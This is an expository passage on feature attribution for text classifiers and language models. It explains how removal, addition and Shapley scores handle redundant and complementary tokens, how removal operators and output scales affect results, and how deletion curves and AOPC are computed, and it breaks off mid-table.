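# Measuring whether tokens matter alone or only together in explanations of text models

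## What it means for a token to matter alone or only together with others

Feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its share in the result. In text models, the parts are tokens, the units a program splits a text into before the model processes it. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark; in the examples below, every token is a whole word. A typical text model is a text classifier, which returns a score for each of several labels. A sentiment classifier, for instance, takes a film review and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how positive it is. An attribution for that review is a list with one number per word, which software usually displays as a heat map over the text.

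Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes one score per token as the most common form of explanation that highlights parts of the input. Such scores are easy to read and fit almost any model, but they don't show whether a token matters alone or only together with others. If the word "great" in a review gets a score of 0.2, the model may respond to "great" whatever else the review contains, or only because some other word is there too. "Great" may also be one of several words, any of which would have had the same effect. Sun gives an example from fact-checking, where a model compares a claim with a passage of evidence. The name "Rodney" occurs in both, and the match between the two occurrences supports the prediction. Separate scores for the two occurrences don't show this match.

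### Faithfulness

An attribution can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who already understood the model would not need an explanation.

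Researchers have not settled on a formal definition of faithfulness. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), most work either defines it informally or equates it with the result of a particular test. That paper defines an attribution as faithful relative to a given model, family of interventions and tolerance, and requires that training has prepared the model for those interventions. For tests that remove tokens, a working definition is enough, in which an explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on.

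Jacovi and Goldberg also identify the assumption behind heat maps that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently of each other. They describe this as an assumption the literature relies on, not necessarily one they endorse. Negation breaks it, because what "good" contributes to a review depends on whether "not" comes before it.

### The model as a function of the tokens kept

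*N* is the set of all tokens in a text, *S* is any subset of them, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output when only the tokens in *S* remain. The full text gives *f*(*N*) and the empty text gives *f*(∅). *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 explanation methods into this scheme. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they track, and how they summarise the values of *f* as one number per feature. Most models cannot run with part of their input missing, so removing a token means replacing it with a substitute, and the substitute affects *f*. For now, we take *f* as given.

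Three quantities do most of the work from here on:

- The **removal effect** of token *i* is *f*(*N*) − *f*(*N* without *i*), the fall in the output when that token alone leaves the full text. Other names for it are occlusion and leave-one-out.
- The **addition effect** of token *i* is *f*({*i*}) − *f*(∅), the rise in the output when that token alone enters an empty text.
- The **joint effect** of a set *A* is the same comparison for several tokens at once: *f*(*N*) − *f*(*N* without *A*) on removal, *f*(*A*) − *f*(∅) on addition.

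If tokens contributed independently, *f*(*S*) would be *f*(∅) plus a fixed amount for each token in *S*. A token's removal and addition effects would then be equal, and a joint effect would be the sum of the separate effects. So if a token's removal and addition effects differ, its contribution depends on what else is in the text. The interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects, and there are dedicated measures for it.

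### Two tokens, two kinds of dependence

The whole difficulty appears even in the smallest possible case, a text of two tokens with an output of either 0 or 1.

| | Either token suffices | Both tokens are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Output with no tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Output with token 1 only, token 2 only | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Output with both tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Removal effects | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Addition effects | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
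| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Tokens are redundant when any one of them is enough to produce the effect, so the output changes only when all of them are removed. Tokens are complementary when the effect requires all of them. Taking one away then removes the whole effect, and adding just one to an empty text leaves the output unchanged. Some papers call complementary tokens synergic or synergistic.

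The phrase "matter only jointly" could describe the tokens in either column, but with opposite meanings. Redundant tokens (left column) look unimportant when removed one at a time, so a removal effect of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the word. Complementary tokens (right column) look unimportant when added one at a time, so the model may use a word even if it doesn't respond to that word alone.

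*Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) describes the difference using the logical terms necessity and sufficiency. Its toy model returns the larger of two inputs, both set to 1. Neither input is necessary, because the output stays 1 if either is removed, and each is sufficient on its own. The effect of removing an input therefore measures necessity, and the effect of adding one measures sufficiency. The paper treats these as two kinds of relevance, and none of the attribution methods it tested on image classifiers was always best on both.

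The Shapley value, in the last row of the table, comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the participants. For text, it is the average rise in the output when token *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the tokens one at a time to an empty text. If two tokens are redundant, the first one added raises the output by 1 and the second by 0, while if they are complementary, the first raises it by 0 and the second by 1. Each token comes first in half of the orders, so its average is 1/2 in either case. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) get the same even split for the product of two inputs, which is the "both necessary" case in algebraic form.

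People often want credit to be split evenly. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues consider repeated features, each of which suffices for the output, and object that a removal-based notion of importance gives each of them zero when they should be equally important. But sharing credit is a different task from finding which features can be removed. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, illustrate this with a chain of three variables in which only the last acts directly on the outcome. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, even though the first two variables add nothing once the last is known. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) proves a similar point for whole models, showing that a model may still receive a positive Shapley value when a mixture of its peers can fully replace it.

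*TempShap* (2026), which explains time-series forecasts, measures the effect of redundancy in a constructed case. Two of eight features are equally noisy copies of the hidden signal that drives the forecast, and the other six are noise. Leave-one-out recovers only about half of the pair's joint value. It does not fall to zero, perhaps because each noisy copy still adds a little to the other. A Shapley-based score recovers roughly all of the joint value when the copies correlate strongly. At a correlation of 0.20 the two methods give indistinguishable results, so the shortfall seems to come from redundancy.

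*ModelLens* (2026) provides a less artificial example, a system that recommends machine-learning models for a given task. Its inputs include a model's name and a text description of the model. Each improves performance significantly on its own, but adds less when the other is present, because the two partly identify the same thing. The Shapley analysis reveals this overlap, which leave-one-out obscures. The measurements concern the system's overall performance rather than single predictions, but one would expect similar overlap between words in a text.

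### An example with six words

A slightly larger example makes it possible to follow all of this through with actual numbers. It is invented, as is its model. The text consists of the words *great*, *superb*, *never*, *dull*, *moving* and *film*, and the output is a score for a positive review, built up from three rules:

- 0.4 if *great* or *superb* is present (one is enough, and the second adds nothing);
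- 0.4 if *never* and *dull* are both present;
- 0.2 if *moving* is present.

The word *film* adds nothing to the score. The full text scores 1.0 and the empty text scores 0. With a real classifier, *dull* on its own would probably lower a review's score. The example leaves that out so that no word ever lowers the score.

| Word | Removal effect | Addition effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
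| great | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| superb | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| never | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| dull | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| moving | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Great* has the same removal effect as *film*, and *never* has the same addition effect as *film*. Apart from *film*, only *moving*, which acts alone, has the same score in both columns. The Shapley column separates *film* from all the other words, but five words with three different roles share the value 0.2.

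Checking that scores add up to the difference between the full text and the empty one does not always expose errors in the single effects. It does in the two-token cases, where the removal effects add up to 0 or 2 but the true difference is 1. Here, all three columns add up to exactly 1.0, even though removal effects count the redundant pair as zero and the complementary pair twice, and addition effects do the reverse. The errors cancel because the two pairs are worth the same amount.

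Removing *great* and *superb* together lowers the model's output by 0.4, although their separate removal effects add up to 0. Removing *never* and *dull* together also lowers it by 0.4, although their separate effects add up to 0.8. The pattern reverses when the tokens are added. Adding *great* and *superb* together raises the output by 0.4, although their separate effects add up to 0.8, and adding *never* and *dull* together raises it by 0.4, although their separate effects add up to 0. For *moving* and *film*, the joint effect is 0.2 for both removal and addition, which equals the sum of their separate effects.

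### How the common attribution methods relate to these effects

Attribution methods disagree a good deal in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement arises because the methods weigh the values of *f* differently.

**Occlusion** is another name for the removal effect. It removes each token from the full text in turn and records how much the output falls. This takes only one extra run of the model per token, but Covert and colleagues note that scores from removing or adding single features neglect complex interactions.

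**Gradient methods** don't delete tokens. They measure how fast the model's output changes as a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, changes slightly. This can miss tokens that matter, because a model's output can level off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, though the input is the only cause of the output. Redundant words produce much the same situation, because there is already enough evidence that a little more or less makes no difference.

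**Integrated gradients**, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x*. The score of input *i* is

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα,

where *F* is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For text, the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros. The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness, and 20 to 300 gradient computations are usually enough.

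Sarpong and Commey calculate that, for the product of two inputs that each equal 1, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give 1/2 to each input when the baseline is (0, 0). With a baseline of (1, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the second input, because only that input changes between the baseline and the final values. The two methods can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, which limits the result, while the Shapley method splits the credit evenly. They call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

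**LIME**, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, creates many variants of the text with random tokens missing, runs the model on each and fits a simple additive formula to the outputs, whose coefficients are the scores. Covert and colleagues prove that the weight given to each variant in the fit determines what the scores mean, at least when the fit has no extra penalty for complexity. If only the full text and the texts lacking one token have weight, the coefficients are the removal effects. If only the empty text and the single-token texts have weight, they are the addition effects. A particular weighting in between yields the Shapley values. In the six-word example, the LIME score of *great* can therefore be 0, 0.2 or 0.4 for the same model and text, depending on the weighting.

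**Shapley-based methods**, of which SHAP is the best known, compute or approximate the average over all orders. Written over subsets, with *n* for the number of tokens, the Shapley value of token *i* is

φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in *S* come before *i* in a random order. An exact calculation takes 2ⁿ values of *f*, which is 64 for six words and more than a million for twenty, so in practice programs sample orders or subsets. Apart from completeness, the value has two properties that matter here. Tokens with identical roles get identical scores, and a token that never changes the output gets zero.

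### A token's contribution across contexts

All of these methods lose information by averaging or selecting, but one can instead keep several numbers per token. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) measure the gain from adding a feature to every possible context, meaning every set of other features. They keep the smallest gain, the largest gain and the gain in the empty context, which is the addition effect. The smallest gain is the unique part of the feature's role. The addition effect minus the smallest gain is the redundant part, and the largest gain minus the addition effect is the synergistic part. They define gains as reductions in prediction error, but the same arithmetic works on the output.

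In the six-word example, the method sorts the words correctly. *Great* has a gain of 0.4 alone and 0 once *superb* is present, so its role is entirely redundant, at 0.4. *Never* has a gain of 0 alone and 0.4 once *dull* is present, so it is 0.4 synergistic. *Moving* has a gain of 0.2 in every context, so it is 0.2 unique. The method again requires many contexts, and their number doubles with each added token. A search that covers only some of them may miss the context with the smallest gain and so overstate how unique a token is.

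Keeping only the smallest gain would not be enough. Zheng and Raskutti propose using the smallest gain to find redundant features, provided that a feature that adds nothing in one context also adds nothing in any larger one. They prove this condition for a statistical setting, under assumptions about how the data arise, but it fails for a single text with complementary words. *Never* adds nothing to the empty text, so its smallest gain is 0 and it would be classed as redundant, even though it adds 0.4 to the rest of the text.

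Removal and addition effects can also both be 0 for tokens that matter. Wang and colleagues mention the logical statement "(A and B) or (C and D)", in which no single condition is necessary or sufficient. A text version could be the review "never dull, not boring", with a score of 1 if *never* and *dull* are both present or *not* and *boring* are both present. Each of the four words has a removal effect of 0, because the other phrase is still intact, and an addition effect of 0, because one word doesn't complete a phrase. Yet the score depends only on these words, and each has a Shapley value of 1/4. Even the three-part profile is incomplete here, because it makes every word purely synergistic and misses that the two phrases are redundant with each other. Removing words in succession does reveal the structure. Once *never* is gone, the removal effect of *not* rises from 0 to 1, while that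 of *dull* stays at 0.

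## Choosing the unit, the output and the way to remove a token

The previous sections take the values of *f*(*S*) as given. To get them from a real model, an analyst has to decide what counts as one token, which of the model's outputs to measure, and what to put in place of a removed token. A poor choice can make two independent words look connected, or hide a connection that the model uses.

### The unit

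A language model's tokenizer often cuts text into pieces that don't match its words. Suppose it cuts *moving* in the six-word example into *mov* and *ing*, and the model responds only to the whole word. Each piece then has a removal effect of 0.2 and an addition effect of 0, so the two form a complementary pair. The measurement is correct, but it reflects only the word's spelling. Removing all the pieces of a word together avoids this.

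Splitting also affects the scores. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) argue in *ICE* that a tokenizer that cuts too finely spreads a word's score thinly over its pieces. But this can't be the only factor. GPT-2, an early language model, needs about eight times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and less than twice as many for French. Yet the tokens that an attention-based explanation ranked highest beat random tokens in 65% of comparisons in Hindi and only 16% in French.

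Larger units can hide interactions between the words inside them. When *never dull* is treated as a single phrase, its removal effect and addition effect are both 0.4, just like those of a word that acts alone. This is the right result for someone who wants to know which phrases matter, but it no longer shows that the model needs both words.

Dependences between larger units can also cancel out. Suppose one unit contains *great* and *never*, and another contains *superb* and *dull*. *Great* and *superb* are redundant, *never* and *dull* are complementary, and the two effects are equal in size. Removing either unit lowers the score by 0.4 and removing both lowers it by 0.8, so the units look independent. The grouping is contrived, since a negation usually stands next to the word it negates, but two paragraphs of a long review could easily repeat each other on one point and depend on each other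 on another.

The length of the text also affects which unit to choose. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted single words from the inputs of classifiers built on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on film reviews of about 20 tokens, by 4.9 on pairs of short sentences, and by only 1.1 on a reading-comprehension task with about 300 tokens per text. Deleting around half of the words lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. In a long text, single words can look irrelevant because so much else remains, so it is more practical to start with phrases or sentences and then split up the ones that matter.

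### Probability or log-odds

A classifier usually computes an unbounded number for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two labels, one label's logit minus the other's equals the first label's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the first label's probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5. The same change in log-odds changes *p* much more when *p* is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1.

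If two cues each add 4 to log-odds that start at 0, a text with both cues has log-odds of 8 and a probability of 0.9997. Removing one cue lowers the probability to 0.982, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. Each removal lowers the log-odds by 4, so the cues are additive on that scale. On the probability scale, the first removal lowers the probability by 0.018 and the second by 0.482. The cues look redundant on this scale because either one alone gives nearly the full probability.

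With a different starting point, the same two cues look different again:

| Log-odds with no cue, one cue, both | Probability with no cue, one cue, both | Fall in probability without one cue | Fall without both | Apparent relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8 | 0.5, 0.982, 0.9997 | 0.018 | 0.500 | redundant |
| −4, 0, 4 | 0.018, 0.5, 0.982 | 0.482 | 0.964 | additive |
| −8, −4, 0 | 0.0003, 0.018, 0.5 | 0.482 | 0.500 | complementary |

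The cues are the same in every row, and only the rest of the text changes, which makes the label more or less likely before either cue is added.

Medical statisticians face the same ambiguity when they test two treatments together. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives three formulas for the interaction, which use differences between response rates, ratios of rates and ratios of odds. For the cues in the first row, the difference formula gives −0.46, where 0 would mean no interaction. The formula using ratios of probabilities gives 0.52 and the one using ratios of odds gives exactly 1, where 1 means no interaction.

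*Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, shows that any non-linear rescaling of additive effects creates interactions that can be detected with enough data. But some interactions don't depend on the scale. If a factor raises the outcome in one setting and lowers it in another, no order-preserving rescaling can remove the reversal. For example, *not* lowers a review's score next to *good* and raises it next to *bad*.

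Exact redundancy also doesn't depend on the output scale. If removing *great* while *superb* is present leaves the output unchanged on one scale, it does so on every scale. The same is true of adding *never* when *dull* is absent. The two cues above are therefore not exactly redundant, because removing one barely moves the probability but lowers the log-odds by 4.

The scale also affects the scores of single features. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) computes Shapley values for a simple model with two independent inputs, using the log-odds, the probability and the yes-or-no decision in turn as the output. The three versions can disagree about which input matters more and about whether an input counts for or against the result. For example, when both inputs are at their average values and the model predicts yes, the log-odds version gives each input zero,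 while the other two give each a positive value.

Language models show similar differences. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used integrated gradients on a model's answers to 120 questions to rank the prompt tokens in three ways: by their contribution to the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same generated token. The correlations between the three rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62.

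A single raw logit is a poor choice of output. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a logit can fall while the model's predictions stay the same. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that a logit can even move in the opposite direction to its probability. The paper recommends subtracting the average of all the logits from it, or using the difference between two logits.

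Log-odds are usually a better starting point than probabilities for separating single effects from joint ones, because a classifier's last layer adds up contributions to the logits before converting them to probabilities. Probabilities are better for measuring how much confidence the model would lose if tokens were removed. Recording both takes almost no extra work.

### Rounding and saturation

Reducing the output to a label loses even more information. If a program reports "positive" whenever the probability exceeds 0.9, either cue in the first row of the table is enough for that label, so the cues look perfectly redundant. With a threshold of 0.99, both cues are needed, so they look perfectly complementary. Rounding the probabilities to one decimal place also makes the removal effect of each cue zero. Accuracy has the same weakness because it changes only when a removal changes the predicted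 label.

Log-probabilities, the usual output for language models, don't solve the problem at the top of the scale. In the first row they are −0.693, −0.018 and −0.0003, so removing one cue again changes almost nothing. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which four models wrote out their reasoning before giving a final answer. With that reasoning in the input, the average negative log-probability of the answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, or probabilities above 99.6%. The reasoning usually states the answer already, so predicting it again is trivial. The paper scores internal parts of the models, not words, but removing a prompt word would also change the output very little, because the reasoning already includes that word's contribution.

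### The likelihood of a fixed response

A generative model returns a text, and a text is not a number that can rise or fall. The usual solution is to keep the model's original response fixed and calculate how probable that response is after a change to the prompt. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) defines this output as

SLP(*x*, *y*) = Σₜ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response and *t* runs over the response's tokens. Nguyen likewise recommends rescoring the original response, because letting the model write a new one answers a different question.

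When the response is held fixed, each of its tokens also serves as input for the next one, so the response can supply evidence that would otherwise have to come from the prompt. When Nguyen divided the credit for each generated token among all preceding tokens, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the total and the question 25%. The earlier output itself depends on the question, so these shares don't show that the question mattered less. Nguyen's remedy is to keep the response in place but give scores only to prompt tokens. The response then receives no credit, but the redundancy between it and the prompt remains. Where the reasoning reveals the answer, scoring the reasoning along with the answer should help, although the sum then also reflects how the model happened to word its reasoning.

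### Ways to remove a token

The removal operator is the rule for closing or filling the gap that a removed token leaves. There are four common ones, illustrated here by removing *never* from the six-word text:

| Operator | Resulting text | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | great superb dull moving film | the neighbours close up and may form a new phrase |
| Mask token | great superb (blank) dull moving film | the model may not know what the blank stands for |
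| Unrelated replacement | great superb window dull moving film | the new word may be evidence for some label |
| Infilling by a language model | great superb hardly dull moving film | the substitute may restore the removed meaning |

One variant of masking, attention masking, leaves the text unchanged and prevents the model from attending to the token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses it because deleting a token shifts the positions of later tokens and requires tokenizing the text again.

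The last two operators correspond to different definitions of a missing feature. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between drawing the missing values independently of the remaining input and drawing them conditional on it. The two are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent, which the words of a sentence hardly ever are.

Infilling can make complementary tokens look redundant. Pham and colleagues give the example of the phrase "hot air balloons", in which BERT can predict each word almost perfectly from the other two. Removing one word has an effect close to zero, however much the classifier depends on it, because BERT puts the same word back. Removing all three can have a larger effect, because BERT no longer has the other words to predict from. The words would therefore look redundant even if they were complementary, meaning that the classifier needed all three. This situation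 is common, as BERT guessed the missing word correctly in 49% to 65% of cases on the three tasks.

### Why removal produces unfamiliar inputs

Removal tests run a model on fragments of text, although it was trained on whole texts. A common objection is that we then can't tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input looked strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, don't accept this for a single trained model, where the output clearly changed because someone replaced the tokens. They object instead that people take an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output also depends on the model's random starting weights and its designers' settings.

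They illustrate this with a model that learns the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask token always produces the same input, a lone mask, which the training data never contained. Every explanation then compares the model's output for the word with its output for the lone mask, which the training data did not determine.

To compare operators, they trained BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, ten times each on two tasks and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They used accuracy as a proxy for how similar the resulting inputs were to those the model was trained on. Mask tokens and attention masking gave the highest accuracy. Replacing a token's embedding with zeros was up to 10.5 percentage points less accurate than using a mask token, and deletion was up to 4.7 points less accurate than attention masking. Averaging over infilled texts produces the most natural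 wording, but was often more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. This is presumably because, once half the text is gone, too little context remains to recover the meaning, and the infilled text is fluent but means something different. Accuracy is an imperfect proxy, though, because it would also stay high if an operator left traces of the removed evidence.

For joint effects, this matters most when many tokens are removed at once. If the output falls sharply because the remaining text is a fragment, the effect of removing the tokens together exceeds the sum of their individual effects, and they look redundant even if the model treats them independently.

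### When the test and the explanation share an operator

Researchers often compare explanations by removing the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how fast the output falls. This comparison is biased if one explanation's scores were computed with the same removal operator. Pham and colleagues showed this using input marginalization, which scores a word by replacing it with BERT's suggestions and averaging the results. They compared it with leave-one-out deletion in two tests that removed up to a fifth of the tokens. The numbers below are areas under the output curve, so lower is better.

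| Task and test operator | Scores from BERT infilling | Scores from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews, BERT infilling | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs, deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT infilling | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each explanation scores higher than the others when the test removes tokens the same way that explanation does. On four measures of other kinds, including agreement with words that people had highlighted, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that infilling was better.

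Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, found much the same with images. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier with 11 ways of replacing pixels, and the methods' ranking by deletion score varied strongly with the replacement. They also proved that the ranking can depend on the replacement even for a linear model, *f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*. Setting input *i* to zero changes the output by *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so the best removal order ranks inputs by that product, which occlusion and integrated gradients recover. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by *w*ᵢ/2 on average, whatever the value of *x*ᵢ, so the best order ranks inputs by weight alone, which the plain gradient recovers.

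The proof doesn't depend on pixels, so it also applies to a text model that is linear in its numerical inputs. The rankings don't carry over to text, because blurring has no obvious counterpart there and deleting a word shortens the input, while greying out a pixel leaves the image the same size.

Picard and colleagues found that replacements that removed more information also pushed images further from the training data, and this trade-off probably applies to text too. In their example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An image generator used to fill in the missing background adds more snow, much as BERT puts back "hot" and "air". They also found that the classifier often predicted a class confidently when the replacement filled the entire image. An analyst of text should therefore check what the model returns for an empty input before treating *f*(∅) as neutral.

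### How often the operator changes the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty measured how much this matters for language models. They took seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks, and had attention and gradients pick the most important fifth of the tokens in each text. They kept those tokens and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, leaving out words that gave away the label. The output was the share of the original prediction that survived,

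(*s*(kept) − *s*(empty)) / (*s*(full) − *s*(empty)),

where *s* is the model's score for the prediction. They then repeated the test with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats.

They illustrate this with "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", where the explanation consists of "gorgeous" and "seductive". The full text scores 0.78 and the empty one 0.50. Deleting the other words gives 0.72, which keeps 79% of the difference between those two scores, and the win rate is 92%. Replacing the other words instead gives 0.61, which keeps 39% of the difference, and the win rate drops to 68%.

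For attention, switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across the 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of the 28 combinations of model and task. The gap was largest for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, where the win rate was 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the two win rates differed by less than a percentage point. On long film reviews, replacement gave the higher win rate for most models, perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves little text. Under deletion, 18 of 56 explanations did worse than random tokens.

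A very small shift can change the verdict on a result near 55%, so the five changed verdicts don't necessarily mean that the operator had a large effect. The median gap on short texts was only 1.7 points. So the operator often makes little difference, but we can't know in advance when it will matter. Basu and Chakraborty advise reporting at least two operators. This also makes sense for joint effects, because evidence that two words are redundant is much more convincing if it appears under both deletion and replacement than if it appears under infilling alone.

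No operator suits every model. In a smaller test on GPT-2, the win rate for attention fell from 59.8% with deletion to about 13% with two kinds of placeholder token. BERT's original training used mask tokens throughout, while GPT-2 was trained to predict the next token, with no blanks in its input. This is probably why Hase and colleagues could recommend mask tokens for BERT-type models, but it is no reason to use them for other models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) also explains softer tests, which blank out tokens at random with probabilities that depend on their scores.

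### Training the model on masked texts

One can train the model to handle incomplete texts instead of looking for a harmless operator. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a second copy of every text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens. Accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between operators almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

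*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) developed the idea into a procedure called masked fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is the last stage of training, in which a general language model learns a specific task. Half of the texts in each batch stay complete. For each text in the other half, the program randomly picks a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. The wide range is necessary because a full removal test removes tokens until none are left, whereas the original training of these models usually masks only 12% or 15% of tokens.

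Madsen and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no overall loss of accuracy on complete texts, although training took about twice as many passes through the data. On fully masked texts, models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common label, but models with masked fine-tuning did not. The researchers also ran a statistical test comparing the model's internal activations on masked texts with those on held-out texts masked at random. With a few exceptions at 100% masking, the test detected nothing unusual after masked fine-tuning, though this doesn't prove that there was no difference.

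The main drawback of masked fine-tuning is that it changes the model being explained. If people use the fine-tuned model, the explanation describes the right model, which is an advantage over retraining a new model after each removal. If an ordinary model is already in use, the results describe a related model instead. Basu and Chakraborty object to a similar fine-tuning method because it shows how a model would behave if it understood incomplete inputs, while an auditor needs to know how the existing model behaves.

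Training on incomplete texts may also change what the analyst wants to measure. Training a model to predict the right label from a tenth of a review rewards it for learning every cue that is enough on its own, which may make it more tolerant of missing words than an ordinary model. In experiments by Hase and colleagues on one question-answering task, removing the most damaging tokens that a random search could find lowered confidence by 56 points for ordinary models, but by only 32 points for models trained on incomplete texts. They attribute such differences to the unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to push an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme. Greater redundancy in the retrained models would also make the drop smaller, and these scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

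## Drawing deletion and insertion curves

A removal effect measures how the model's output changes when one token is removed from the full text. A deletion curve shows the output as tokens are removed one after another until none are left, so it can reveal redundancy that single removals miss. An insertion curve starts with an empty text and shows the output as tokens are added until the text is complete.

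### The procedure

Once the unit, the output and the removal operator are settled, the steps are as follows:

1. Score every token with the explanation under study and rank the tokens from highest to lowest.
2. Run the model on the full text and record the output.
3. Remove the top token, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, and record the output each time. This order is called most-important-first, or MoRF (most relevant first).
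4. Return to the full text and remove tokens from the bottom of the ranking upwards. This is least-important-first, or LeRF.
5. Repeat the removal in several random orders and average the resulting curves.
6. Summarise each curve as one number.

The ranking normally comes from the full text and stays fixed as tokens are removed. *Greedy pruning* instead re-ranks the remaining tokens after each removal. At each step, the program tries removing each remaining token and deletes the one whose loss does the least damage. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) applies this method to the reasoning that a language model writes out before an answer. Greedy pruning takes interactions between tokens into account, but it produces its own order, so it doesn't test a given list of scores.

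Before step 1, the experimenter must choose whether to rank tokens by signed or absolute score. With signed scores, tokens that count against the prediction rank at the bottom, so least-important-first removal starts with them and the output may rise. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains models that combine images and text, uses absolute scores. This moves strong opposing tokens to the top and leaves only tokens with little influence either way at the bottom.

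### From a curve to a number

The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For a text of *n* tokens it is

AOPC = (1/*n*) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ [*f*(*N*) − *f*(*N* without the first *i* tokens)],

which is the average fall in the output over all removal steps. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define two scores from it. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC under most-important-first removal, and higher is better, because removing important tokens should lower the output quickly. Sufficiency is the AOPC under least-important-first removal, and lower is better, because the output should hold up while unimportant tokens leave. The name is confusing, since a low sufficiency score means that the top tokens *are* sufficient.

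The formula can also be written in terms of the separate drops along the curve. If *d*ᵢ is the drop at step *i*, it counts at that step and at every later one, so

AOPC = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ *d*ᵢ × (*n* − *i* + 1)/*n*.

Each drop is weighted by how early it comes, from 1 at the first step to 1/*n* at the last. If the full and empty texts are the same, the drops add up to the same total in every order, so orders differ only in how early the drops come.

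### The curve of the six-word example

In the six-word example, *never* and *dull* have the largest removal effects, followed by *moving*, and *great*, *superb* and *film* tie at 0. If we break ties by listing order, the ranking is *never, dull, moving, great, superb, film*.

| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
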